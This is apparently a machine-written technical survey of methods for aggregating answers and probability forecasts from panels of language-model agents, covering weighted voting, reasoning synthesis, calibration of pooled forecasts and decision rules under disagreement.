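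Usually nobody knows the accuracies, but the agents' agreement with one another can reveal them. On yes-or-no questions, two independent agents agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, agents 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and agents 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The only accuracies above one half that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. One version of Optimal Weight estimates accuracies by finding the values that best match the observed agreement.

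Inverse Surprising Popularity, their other rule, uses the agreement rates directly. For each agent, it calculates how likely a "yes" would be if each of the other agents had voted the opposite way, and averages the results. The sum of these averages is the expected number of yes votes. The rule picks "yes" if the actual number is higher and "no" if it is lower.

Ai and colleagues give an example with two agents that are always right and two that guess. When the right answer is yes and both guessers vote no, a majority vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule uses past agreement to predict 2.33 yes votes, because the two accurate agents always agree with each other. The actual count of two is lower than predicted, so the rule picks "no". The inverse rule predicts 1.67 yes votes, so it picks "yes". Over all the ways the guessers can vote, the inverse rule is always right, the majority vote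 is right 87.5 percent of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 75 percent of the time.

Agents that always agree are good agents in this example, but they could also be copies of each other. Suppose two copies with an accuracy of 0.6 always give the same answer, and two independent agents each have an accuracy of 0.9. When the copies say yes and the independent agents say no, the inverse rule gives yes as the answer, because two yes votes are more than the expected 1.88. The independent agents are right in 98 percent of such cases. Anyone who uses these rules should therefore remove near-duplicates from the panel first.

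In the main experiment, four models from different families answered questions from three datasets. They judged which of two responses was better (UltraFeedback), answered multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and predicted which women would drop out of a maternal health telephone service in India (ARMMAN).

| Dataset | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
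|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote are small but consistent. The version of Optimal Weight that fits agreement rates beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and datasets. The weighted rules still gained 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points with all eight models on one panel, including pairs from the same family, so the similarity between related models did less damage than exact copies would.

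These gains are probably weak evidence about how minority views fare, though. To overturn a 3-to-1 vote, one agent's weight has to exceed the combined weight of the other three. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o was right 73 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 72 percent, so neither could outweigh the other and two more agents. The improvement there almost certainly came from breaking 2-to-2 ties. Ties also explain much of the result on a harder set of MMLU questions, where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Optimal Weight was right on 24.8 percent of these questions and the majority vote on 17.2 percent. The right answer could get at most two votes, so the majority vote could succeed only through a lucky tie-break.

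The proof that the inverse rule beats majority voting shows only that the right answer has a larger average lead under the inverse rule, which doesn't mean it wins more often. When the agents are equally accurate, the proof still gives the inverse rule a larger lead, even though Ai and colleagues prove elsewhere in the paper that no rule can beat a majority vote in that case.

*Minority Sentinel* trains a small conventional classifier on records of how agents behaved in past debates with known outcomes, so that it can recognise when the minority is right and the vote should be overturned. In debates among three different models on six benchmarks, the minority was right in roughly one in four split cases, so reversing every split would probably do more harm than good. He et al. chose a classifier over a language-model judge because a judge would share many of the agents' blind spots.

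### Giving a final model all the reasoning

None of the vote-based rules can correct a unanimous mistake, because they can only choose an answer that some agent gave. A model that reads the agents' full reasoning can correct one by combining sound steps from different agents into an answer that none of them reached. For example, one agent may set up a problem correctly but make an arithmetic error, while another makes a wrong assumption but calculates correctly.

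*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read several sampled solutions together, then reconcile, correct and combine them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a single solution from Qwen3-1.7B was right 35 percent of the time, a majority vote 45 percent and the trained model 50 percent. Reading a few solutions also took less computation than generating the larger number that a vote would need.

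*Beyond Consensus: Trace-Level Synthesis in Mixture of Agents* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports that a reading model sometimes found the right solution even when every agent had agreed on a wrong one. It consistently corrected more answers than it spoiled. The paper's system rewords the question to get varied solutions from a single model, uses the majority's answer as an anchor and always runs the final reading, even after a unanimous vote. It scored 73.2 percent on the science questions of GPQA and 91.1 percent on 90 AIME problems, and it outperformed panels of different models. HCP-MAD, by contrast, stops as soon as its two agents agree, which saves money but means it cannot catch a mistake they share.

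The reading step is worthwhile only if the reader corrects more wrong majority answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose the majority is right on 80 of 100 questions and the reader corrects a third of the 20 wrong answers. It gains about 6.7 answers, so it must spoil fewer than 8.3 percent of the 80 right ones to improve on the majority. This limit falls as the majority becomes more accurate. If the majority is right on 95 questions and the reader still corrects a third of the wrong answers, the limit is 1.8 percent.

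*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts how often answers change between right and wrong when agents communicate. With three agents, 19.5 percent of cases moved from a wrong initial majority to a right final answer, and about 40 percent stayed wrong, so communication corrected roughly a third of wrong majorities. With five and seven agents, the share of cases corrected was only slightly higher, at about 22 percent, and larger groups more often overrode a minority that had been right. A team testing a reading model should keep the same counts, because a one-point gain in accuracy over 100 cases could come from one correction and no new errors, or from sixteen corrections and fifteen new errors.

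*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) suggests that the gain over a majority vote can be small. Its method merges the steps of all the solutions into a graph and gives more weight to steps that several solutions share. With four solutions per question, its overall accuracy was 67.5 percent, against 67.4 percent for a majority vote. With twelve, it was 69.9 percent, against 68.9 percent. The method gained 4.2 percentage points on a set of medical questions but lost half a point on a set of logic problems. Because shared steps get more weight, a decisive step that only one agent found still counts for little.

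*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) finds the points where the agents' reasoning first diverges and has a model compare the branches there instead of counting steps. This comparison is often easier than checking whole solutions. The model is trained on past cases where the majority was wrong, so that it learns to penalise popular errors and reward a minority with better evidence.

The final model can still favour an answer for bad reasons. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) cites evidence that language models respond to how often an answer appears, where it appears in the prompt, how it is written and which model wrote it. If frequency influences the final model, it may repeat the majority vote while using more computation. Removing model names and vote counts and shuffling the solutions should reduce some of this, but four of the five solutions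 in the prompt will still end with the same number.

Blending may also suit panels built from one model better than mixed panels. Maryanskyy and colleagues (2026) note that teams of different models have outperformed single models, but that teams built from one model consistently win when a final model blends the answers. The result of Fadnavis and colleagues fits this pattern, since their varied solutions all came from one model. In mathematics and science, readers can often check whether a step is valid. Where they can't, selecting one answer and printing the strongest dissent next to it looks safer than merging the answers, because a merged answer can drop a minority's point without anyone noticing.

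### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it keeps | What it needs in advance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote threshold | Whether support was strong enough to answer | A threshold chosen on cases with known answers | Most agents share one mistake |
| Majority answer with a minority statement | The dissenting answers, often with reasons | Cut-offs or a format for reporting dissent | Invented dissent crowds the report, or the summarising model drops real dissent |
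| Surprisingly popular rule | Dissent from agents that expected to be outvoted | Each agent's prediction of the others' answers | No informed minority exists |
| Optimal Weight | Dissent from more accurate agents | The agents' accuracies, or many questions from which to estimate them | Agents make the same errors, so agreement looks like accuracy |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | Dissent supported by past patterns of agreement | Many questions answered by the same agents | Near-copies on the panel gain undue influence |
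| Classifier trained on past debates | Dissent that resembles earlier cases where the minority was right | Debate records with known answers | New cases differ from the training records |
| Final model that reads all reasoning | Sound steps, including those in wrong answers | A capable reader, sometimes trained on majority failures | The reader shares the agents' errors, follows the most common answer or spoils a right one |

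## Turning disagreement into a calibrated probability

Most of the rules above pick an answer or withhold one. Someone who has to decide how much to risk on an answer also needs to know how likely it is to be right. A panel's votes and forecasts don't give that probability directly, but past results can help convert them into one.

### Why a vote share is not a probability of being right

If four out of five agents say yes, the 80 percent vote share is the chance that a randomly chosen agent said yes. The chance that yes is the right answer can be higher, as it is when the agents are independent and each is right 70 percent of the time. It can also be lower, since Kohli's nine models were sometimes unanimous and wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the leading answer always has at least half the votes, so the share alone can't show that the majority is probably wrong.

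The vote share is also misleading when a question has several right answers. Suppose five agents each name a country that borders France. Two say Spain and the others say Belgium, Italy and Germany. All five are right, but the leading answer has a share of only 40 percent, the same as if the other three were wrong. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies this problem with 12,000 questions that have one, two, four or six right answers. Its remedy is to add up the probabilities of several leading answers instead of using only the top one.

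A team with past results can report how often similar majorities were right instead of reporting the vote share. If the majority was right in 170 of the last 200 votes that split 4 to 1 on similar questions, the system can report 85 percent for the next such split. This corrects the calibration, but every 4-to-1 split still gets the same figure.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

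Averaging agents' probabilities can produce a miscalibrated forecast even when every agent is calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that this happens with any weighted average in which at least two agents with nonzero weight sometimes give different forecasts.

Suppose a supplier delivers on time half the time, and two agents each have an independent source that points to the right answer 80 percent of the time. Each agent gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. When both give 0.8, the average is 0.8. But each source alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for an on-time delivery, so together they give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The average is too close to 0.5 because averaging treats the second forecast as a repeat of the first, when it adds new evidence. When the agents disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct.

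The average can still be more accurate than the individual agents. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. In this example, each agent scores 0.160 and the average scores 0.131. Replacing averages of 0.8 with 0.94 and averages of 0.2 with 0.06 improves the score to 0.118.

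The theorem has a short proof, which also shows how disagreement comes into it. Let y be the outcome, p_i an agent's forecast and p̄ the average forecast, and let E stand for the average over many questions. Since each agent is calibrated, E[y × p_i] = E[p_i²]. If p̄ were calibrated as well, E[y × p̄] would equal E[p̄²]. But the average of the agents' squared forecasts exceeds the square of their average by the variance among the agents, so

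E[y × p̄] − E[p̄²] = E[variance among the agents]

This is zero only if the agents always agree. The best straight-line correction moves each average away from the overall frequency of yes by a factor of

1 + E[variance among the agents] / (variance of p̄ across questions)

In the example, the factor is 1 + 0.0288/0.0612, or 1.47, which moves 0.8 to 0.94. The more that calibrated agents have disagreed in the past, the more their average needs stretching, because past disagreement suggests that they have different information. But the factor depends on the panel's history and doesn't indicate whether today's split is unusual.

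Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average using a curve from the beta distribution, with two parameters fitted to past outcomes. The average stays the same if both parameters are 1. If both are 2, an average of 0.6 becomes 0.65 and 0.8 becomes 0.90. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature.

The theorem doesn't apply when agents are overconfident, as language models often are. If the two agents in the example gave 0.94 instead of 0.8, and 0.06 instead of 0.2, their average would be perfectly calibrated, because their overconfidence would exactly cancel the underconfidence that averaging adds. Outcome data are therefore needed to determine whether a real panel's average needs stretching, shrinking or neither.

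### Logarithmic pools and extremizing

The linear pool averages probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability P:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = Σ w_i × ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

The weights w_i add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. In Panel B, the odds are 9, 9, 9, 0.25 and 0.11. Their product is 20.25 and its fifth root is 1.83, which gives a probability of 1.83/2.83, or 0.65. In Panel A, the five odds are all close to 1.5, so the probability is about 0.60.

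*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the logarithmic pool usually gives a sharper forecast than the linear pool but is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the agent at 0.1 in Panel B said 0.001 instead, the linear pool would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.65 to 0.42. The larger drop is reasonable if the agent has seen an announcement that the factory has closed, but a serious problem if it has misread a date.

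The logarithmic pool also handles shared news more consistently. Suppose all five agents in Panel B learn something that doubles the odds of a delivery. The logarithmic pool gives 0.78 whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.67 if the update comes before pooling and 0.75 if it comes after.

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 0.5 by multiplying its log-odds by a number d greater than 1. For a logarithmic pool of n agents with equal weights, the formula is

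ln(P / (1 − P)) = (d / n) × Σ ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

Setting d = 1 gives the logarithmic pool. Setting d = n adds up the agents' log-odds, which is correct if the agents are calibrated, have independent evidence and would all have said 0.5 without that evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses √3 (about 1.73), a value between these extremes that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022.

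| Rule | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic pool (d = 1) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized (d = √3) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Added log-odds (d = 5) | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The panel with two strong dissenters gets the higher probability because its three agents at 0.9 have strong evidence for yes, while no agent in Panel A has strong evidence either way. One of the three cancels the agent at 0.1, which leaves two agents at 0.9 against one at 0.2.

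The result of adding log-odds depends heavily on the starting probability. If this supplier delivers on time 60 percent of the time, an agent that says 0.60 may just be repeating that figure, and adding up five such forecasts counts it five times. The correction is to divide the product of the agents' odds by the starting odds once for every agent after the first. For Panel B this gives 20.25 / 1.5⁴ = 4, or a probability of 0.80. Panel A's probability returns to 0.60 because its agents have almost no information beyond the supplier's record.

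The overlap between the agents' evidence matters even more. Suppose again that the starting probability is 0.5, but the three agents at 0.9 all read the same press release. Their forecasts should count as one, so the odds are 9 × 0.25 × 0.11 = 0.25 and the probability of a delivery is 0.20. If instead the two dissenters share a source and the other three have independent ones, the probability is about 0.99. The same five forecasts can therefore support either figure, depending on which agents share sources. A system that records each agent's sources has a much better basis for choosing between these figures than one that stores only the forecasts.

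Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, provide some evidence on how much language models' forecasts overlap. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events that scores forecasts once the outcomes are known. They divided 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, then combined pairs of models, fitting the weights on half the questions and testing them on the rest. One of their rules multiplies each model's log-odds by a weight, and the weights don't have to add up to 1. If both models were calibrated, started from even odds and had independent evidence, each weight would be 1, for a total of 2.

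In the best pair from each group, the two weights added up to between 0.76 and 1.58, and to 1.10 or less in 14 of the 16 groups. These sums are close to the 1 of a plain logarithmic pool and far from the 2 of adding log-odds. Overlapping evidence may explain this, but overconfident models would also get low weights. Either way, a team that treats two language models as independent will probably produce forecasts that are too extreme.

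### Estimating confidence from the agents' reasoning

If the right probability depends on what the agents know, it should help to examine their reasoning as well as their answers. Jiang's DiscoUQ uses both to estimate how likely the majority answer is to be correct on questions with fixed answer options.

For each split, the language model reads the five agents' reasoning and rates it on six points:

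- how far the two sides rely on the same evidence
- how much new information the minority introduces
- how sound the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides diverge early, midway or only at the conclusion.

A logistic regression combines these ratings with the vote share. A second version replaces the ratings with distances between the agents' reasoning. It represents each agent's reasoning as a list of 1,024 numbers and measures, for example, how far the minority is from the majority and how tightly the majority clusters. A third version feeds both kinds of information and the agents' stated confidence into a small neural network.

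Jiang tested the three versions on 2,750 questions from four benchmarks. The comparison included a model that read all five responses, then gave its own answer and confidence. These are the averages over the four benchmarks:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Fitted to questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.770 | 0.084 | no |
| Model that reads all five responses | 0.791 | 0.098 | no |
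| DiscoUQ with ratings | 0.802 | 0.036 | yes |
| DiscoUQ with distances | 0.773 | 0.040 | yes |
| DiscoUQ with a neural network | 0.790 | 0.042 | yes |

The last column suggests that calibration improved simply because DiscoUQ was fitted to known answers. Every version was trained on questions with known answers from the same benchmark, while the vote share and the reading model's confidence were compared unadjusted. Fitting almost any score to known answers improves its calibration. For example, the version with distances was hardly better than the vote share at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.773 against 0.770) but had less than half the calibration error.

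A fairer baseline would be a logistic regression on the vote share alone. Jiang reports the AUROC of such a model on StrategyQA, but not its calibration error. Even though it was fitted, DiscoUQ with ratings was less well calibrated than the raw vote share on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions (calibration error of 0.062 against 0.037). *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) also learns probabilities from patterns of agreement and reports that they are better calibrated than the models' raw confidence, but this too compares a fitted method with an unfitted baseline.

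The gain in AUROC is better evidence that the reasoning helps, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, which rescaling doesn't change. On StrategyQA, the ratings raised AUROC from 0.637 for the vote share alone to 0.706. Removing the most useful rating, how certain the majority sounded, lowered it to 0.683. The vote share could hardly separate closely divided questions from one another. On those in MMLU, the majority was right 17.9 percent of the time when DiscoUQ gave low confidence and 84.6 percent of the time when it gave high confidence.

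The ranking also carried over to new kinds of questions. When Jiang trained the regression on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was again 0.802. The test didn't measure calibration, which is more likely than the ranking to get worse because majorities are right more often on some benchmarks than others. A team that moves DiscoUQ to a new kind of question will probably need to refit it.

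DiscoUQ is less useful when the agents all agree, which they did on 41 percent of the questions. The model rates only split panels, and unanimous ones get default ratings. Using the agents' stated confidence and an earlier round of analysis, Jiang could still partly separate right from wrong unanimous answers, but the AUROC on StrategyQA was only 0.59.

The model that reads all five responses can reject the majority's answer, an advantage that its average AUROC doesn't capture. On MMLU, it could answer 91 percent of the questions at 95 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for DiscoUQ with ratings and 40 percent using the vote share. The reading model also ranked answers better than DiscoUQ when the votes were closely divided (0.736 against 0.711). Someone with a set of known answers could also fit the reading model's confidence to them, which might outperform both methods.

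### What changes when the panel mixes models

Jiang also replaced two of the five Qwen agents with agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model. The mixed panel disagreed less often, but its disagreements were a better indicator of whether the majority was right.

| | StrategyQA, one model | StrategyQA, mixed | TruthfulQA, one model | TruthfulQA, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a split | 53.0% | 45.6% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
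| AUROC of the vote share | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.798 | 0.881 |
| AUROC of DiscoUQ with ratings | 0.706 | 0.687 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

On TruthfulQA, the mixed panel's vote share did better than DiscoUQ with a single model. On StrategyQA, mixing the models helped the vote share but made DiscoUQ slightly worse. Adding a different model may therefore provide some of the benefit of analysing the reasoning, with less work.

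The reason for the improvement is less clear. Jiang suggests that the weaker Llama model tends to agree with the majority, but the agents answered separately, so it couldn't have followed the others. If the agents' numbering matches the order of Jiang's list of roles, Llama took over the roles of devil's advocate and intuitive responder. A small model might be less persistent as a devil's advocate, which would remove some artificial objections and make the remaining splits more informative. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving Llama different roles.

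*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looks at the same question without assigned roles. It combines how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts with how much they differ from other models' answers. In one set of results, disagreement between models was almost useless by itself, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.52. Adding it to a model's own variation raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.768 for Mistral-7B and from 0.810 to 0.833 for Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.764 to 0.753.

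The combination helped on most tasks, especially where models were confidently wrong. A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain when judged only by its own answers, but comparing them with another model's answers may reveal the mistake.

### Whether the spread improves on a recalibrated average

For forecasts of future events, correcting the average has worked about as well as methods that use the disagreement. The clearest evidence comes from *AIA Forecaster*, which makes ten forecasts for each question. A supervisor agent then identifies where they disagree, searches for information to settle the disagreement, and replaces the average if it is highly confident in its revision. The last step multiplies the forecast's log-odds by √3, a form of Platt scaling. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the Brier scores were:

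| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that investigates disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized (d = √3) | 0.1085 |
| Average, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Full system, with supervisor and rescaling | 0.1076 |

The rescaled average doesn't account for how far apart the ten forecasts are, yet it scored as well as the full system. The extremized logarithmic pool reflects the spread, and it scored slightly worse. The report recommends keeping the supervisor, but these scores suggest that the supervisor added nothing once the average was rescaled. Investigating disagreements helped before rescaling, and it could help more with a different panel. Ten runs of one system probably find much the same evidence, so their spread may be mostly noise.

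A supervisor that didn't search for new information scored 0.1168, worse than the average. Another that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191. So the full supervisor's benefit came from looking things up rather than rereading what the agents had written.

Rescaling by a fixed amount can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor of √3 to the averages of a different panel, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent, as the squared error on a test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 rose by 61 percent. That panel's averages were apparently not too cautious before rescaling. A factor fitted to past outcomes is safer, though it may not transfer perfectly either. When *AIA Forecaster* fitted the rescaling to a different set of questions,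 the score was 0.1104, better than with no rescaling but worse than with the fixed factor.

Peng and colleagues argue that recalibration can't explain the gains from combining models. Their most successful method was a linear pool with fitted weights that didn't have to add up to 1. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. With fitted linear weights, 69 percent of the 1,121 pairs had a calibration error no higher than the strongest model's, compared with 24 percent for a simple average. As a control, they recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best of these recalibrated models matched the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups.

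The gains were largest in five groups, and in all five the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In one of them, a pair with weights of 0.45 and 0.23 lowered the Brier score from 0.180 to 0.152. That pair's forecast could never exceed 0.68, even if both models were certain of yes. Much of the gain in these groups may therefore have come from correcting a tendency to overestimate the probability of yes. The control could also correct this tendency, but with a differently shaped curve. Multiplying each single model's probability by a fitted constant would have been a closer comparison.

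Selection may also have favored the pairs, because Peng and colleagues chose the best pair and the best recalibrated model by their scores on the test questions, and had far more pairs than models to choose from. Combining more than two models offered little further benefit. Three models produced a successful combination in 12 groups, and four or five did so in 11.

Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) makes a stronger case for disagreement as a signal. Fifteen models without internet access estimated probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven fitted a logistic regression to the models' forecasts on 160 earlier questions and tested it on 94 that were resolved after every model's training had ended. The average of the fifteen models had a Brier score of 0.313, and the regression scored 0.241.

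The average scored worse than always answering 0.5, which would score 0.25, so most of the regression's improvement could have come from making less confident predictions. Among the ten models that ran in the cloud, the logarithmic pool scored worse (0.360) than the linear pool (0.312) because its forecasts were sharper, and sharper forecasts are penalized more when the models are often wrong.

Recalibration doesn't explain all of the regression's advantage over the average. The average had an AUROC of 0.498, so it ranked the questions no better than chance, and stretching or shrinking it would not have changed that. The regression reached 0.633. It gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined probability. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, while a model's accuracy had almost no relation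 to its weight.

Douven then searched for a simple formula that would approximate a neural network trained on the same forecasts. The simplest useful one depended only on the difference between two models:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(Gemini Pro's forecast − Claude Haiku's forecast))

This scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression. But the formula returns 0.5 whenever the two models agree, even if both give 0.95, and its output is always between 0.27 and 0.73. Because it stays close to 0.5, a rule like this can score well where the models' predictions contain little information, but it would do badly on questions that both models can answer. With only 94 test questions, the improvement on 0.25 is too small to show that the difference between these two models would be informative elsewhere.

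A team can test whether the spread of forecasts on its own panel is informative by fitting two logistic regressions to half of a set of past questions with known outcomes and testing them on the other half. The first uses only the log-odds of the average forecast. The second also uses the variance among the agents' forecasts and the product of that variance and the log-odds. The product lets the regression move a forecast towards 0.5 or away from it when the spread is wide, whichever side of 0.5 the forecast is on. If the second regression doesn't have a better Brier score on the test questions, the recalibrated average from the first is the better choice for the stated probability.

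## When a split should change the decision

How far the agents disagreed may matter to a decision even when a recalibrated average of their predictions is the best available probability. There is a good argument for ignoring the disagreement in that case, but it rests on assumptions that many real decisions don't meet.

### Why disagreement can be irrelevant

Suppose a buyer can take or decline a bet that pays 1 if the supplier delivers by Friday and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the probability of delivery by Friday is p, the bet's expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. When p is 0.60, the expected value is 0.2, so the buyer should take the bet.

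Calculating the bet's expected value from each forecast and then averaging gives the same result. In Panel B, the bet is worth 0.8 under each forecast of 0.9, −0.6 under the forecast of 0.2 and −0.8 under the forecast of 0.1. These values average 0.2, as do those in Panel A. The expected value is linear in the probability, so only the mean forecast matters.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reaches this conclusion using the example of nuclear power plant failures. Howard imagines a "definitive number", which a person would adopt as their probability if they knew it. Someone who is unsure of this number and has to decide without learning more should use its mean rather than its median. In Panel B the median is 0.9, which would make the bet look four times as valuable as it is. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, goes further and argues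 that a theory of rational choice needs no separate category for "ambiguous" probabilities.

The argument assumes that the pooled probability is right. It also assumes that the buyer makes a single decision, can't learn anything more before making it, and is the only person whose gains and losses count.

### What it is worth to settle the disagreement

Suppose the buyer can first find out which side of Panel B is right, perhaps by checking whether there is a strike at the port. There is a 3/5 chance that the check supports the three agents at 0.9 and a 2/5 chance that it supports the two dissenters, whose average is 0.15. The overall probability of a delivery is still 0.60.

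If the check supports the majority, the bet is worth 0.8 and the buyer takes it. If it supports the dissenters, the bet is worth −0.7 and the buyer declines. The bet with the check is therefore worth 3/5 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.2 without it, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to 0.28 for the check. The difference arises because the check prevents a loss of 0.7 in two cases out of five.

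For Panel A, learning which agent is right has no value to the buyer, who would take the bet even if the lowest forecast, 0.58, were right.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives the general form of this calculation. A check lets a person choose the best action for each possible result instead of one action for all of them. A free check therefore never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it only if some result would change what the person does.

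So a wide spread doesn't always justify a check. If a panel's forecasts ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, the buyer would take the bet whichever agent was right. A narrow spread can matter if the decision is close. If the bet gained 2 on a win and lost 3 on a loss, it would break even at 0.60, and learning which agent was right would be worth 0.02 for Panel A and 0.90 for Panel B. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends deriving a measure of uncertainty from the decision and its losses, and warns that D can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

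The value of 0.28 assumes that each side's chance of being right equals its share of the vote. If majorities in similar splits have been right 90 percent of the time, the pooled probability is about 0.83 and the check is worth only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

Checks can also be wrong. With the original weights, a check that identifies the right side with probability a is worth 0.76a − 0.48, or about 0.13 at 80 percent accuracy. Below about 63 percent, the check is worth nothing because the bet would be worth taking whatever the result. A human reviewer is a check of this kind, but accounting for the reviewer's costs and errors requires a fuller model.

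The check must also be able to settle the question. Asking the same five agents fifty more times won't reveal whether there is a strike. Young's hidden coin example illustrates that more data of the same kind can be useless, and Young also gives cases where it increases the uncertainty.

More information can still be useful when all five agents agree. Someone who could learn in advance whether the delivery would arrive would win 1 six times out of ten and never lose, an improvement of 0.4 with either panel. A call to the supplier might provide some of that value.

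### When the same question comes up again

Disagreement also matters in a series of similar decisions, because the first outcome is evidence about which side is right. Suppose the buyer orders two deliveries, and whichever forecast is right applies to each independently.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive on time | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Neither arrives on time | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Second is on time, if the first was | 0.60 | 0.83 |
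| Second is on time, if the first was late | 0.60 | 0.26 |

A factory that needs at least one of the two deliveries faces nearly twice the risk with Panel B as with Panel A. But a buyer who can bet on the deliveries one after the other does better with Panel B, because the buyer can stop after a late delivery. The two bets are worth 0.40 with Panel A and 0.59 with Panel B.

Howard makes the same point about nuclear plants: if one plant in a group fails, the probability of a second failure can rise considerably. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decisions requires accurate joint predictions (probabilities for several outcomes together). *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates this with two coins that have the same chance of heads on a single toss but different probabilities over a series of tosses.

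### Guarding against the worst forecast

Some decision rules never reduce the forecasts to one probability. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal version 1989) presents the best known of these rules, starting from a thought experiment by Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People often don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this preference, because they would have to believe that black and red are both less than 50 percent likely in the second urn.

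Under the maxmin rule, a person keeps a set C of probability distributions that they consider possible. They calculate each option's expected utility under every distribution P in C and judge the option by the lowest result:

value of an option = min over P in C of (expected utility under P)

They then choose the option with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. With the second urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours in the urn.

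Suppose C consists of the agents' forecasts. The lowest forecast in Panel A is 0.58, which makes the bet worth 0.16, so the buyer takes it. The lowest in Panel B is 0.1, which makes the bet worth −0.8, so the buyer declines. The buyer would also decline the opposite bet, which pays 1 if the delivery is late, because three agents put the chance of a late delivery at only 0.1. If 0.60 is the right forecast, the buyer gives up an expected gain of 0.2 by declining the first bet.

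Fear of a large loss isn't enough to justify maxmin, which adds caution about the probability itself. An ordinary expected-value calculation already accounts for the size of the loss. If the original bet lost 10 instead of 1 on a late delivery, it would be worth 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 at a probability of 0.60, and the ordinary calculation would reject it with either panel.

The main objection to maxmin is that a single faulty or hostile agent can determine the outcome. Suppose a buyer has to choose between two suppliers. Four agents give Supplier X a 0.9 chance of delivering on time, and a fifth gives it 0.1. All five give Supplier Y a 0.6 chance. A buyer using maxmin would choose Supplier Y, because the rule compares only the lowest estimate for each supplier. Adding a hundred more agents who give Supplier X 0.9 wouldn't change the choice.

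The result depends heavily on which forecasts C includes. *Second order beliefs models* (2014) notes that taking the minimum is very pessimistic if C contains everything compatible with the evidence, but much less so if C is smaller. A team can exclude unreliable agents, but it should choose the test of reliability, such as past accuracy, before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise it could pick a test that excludes the agents that dissent.

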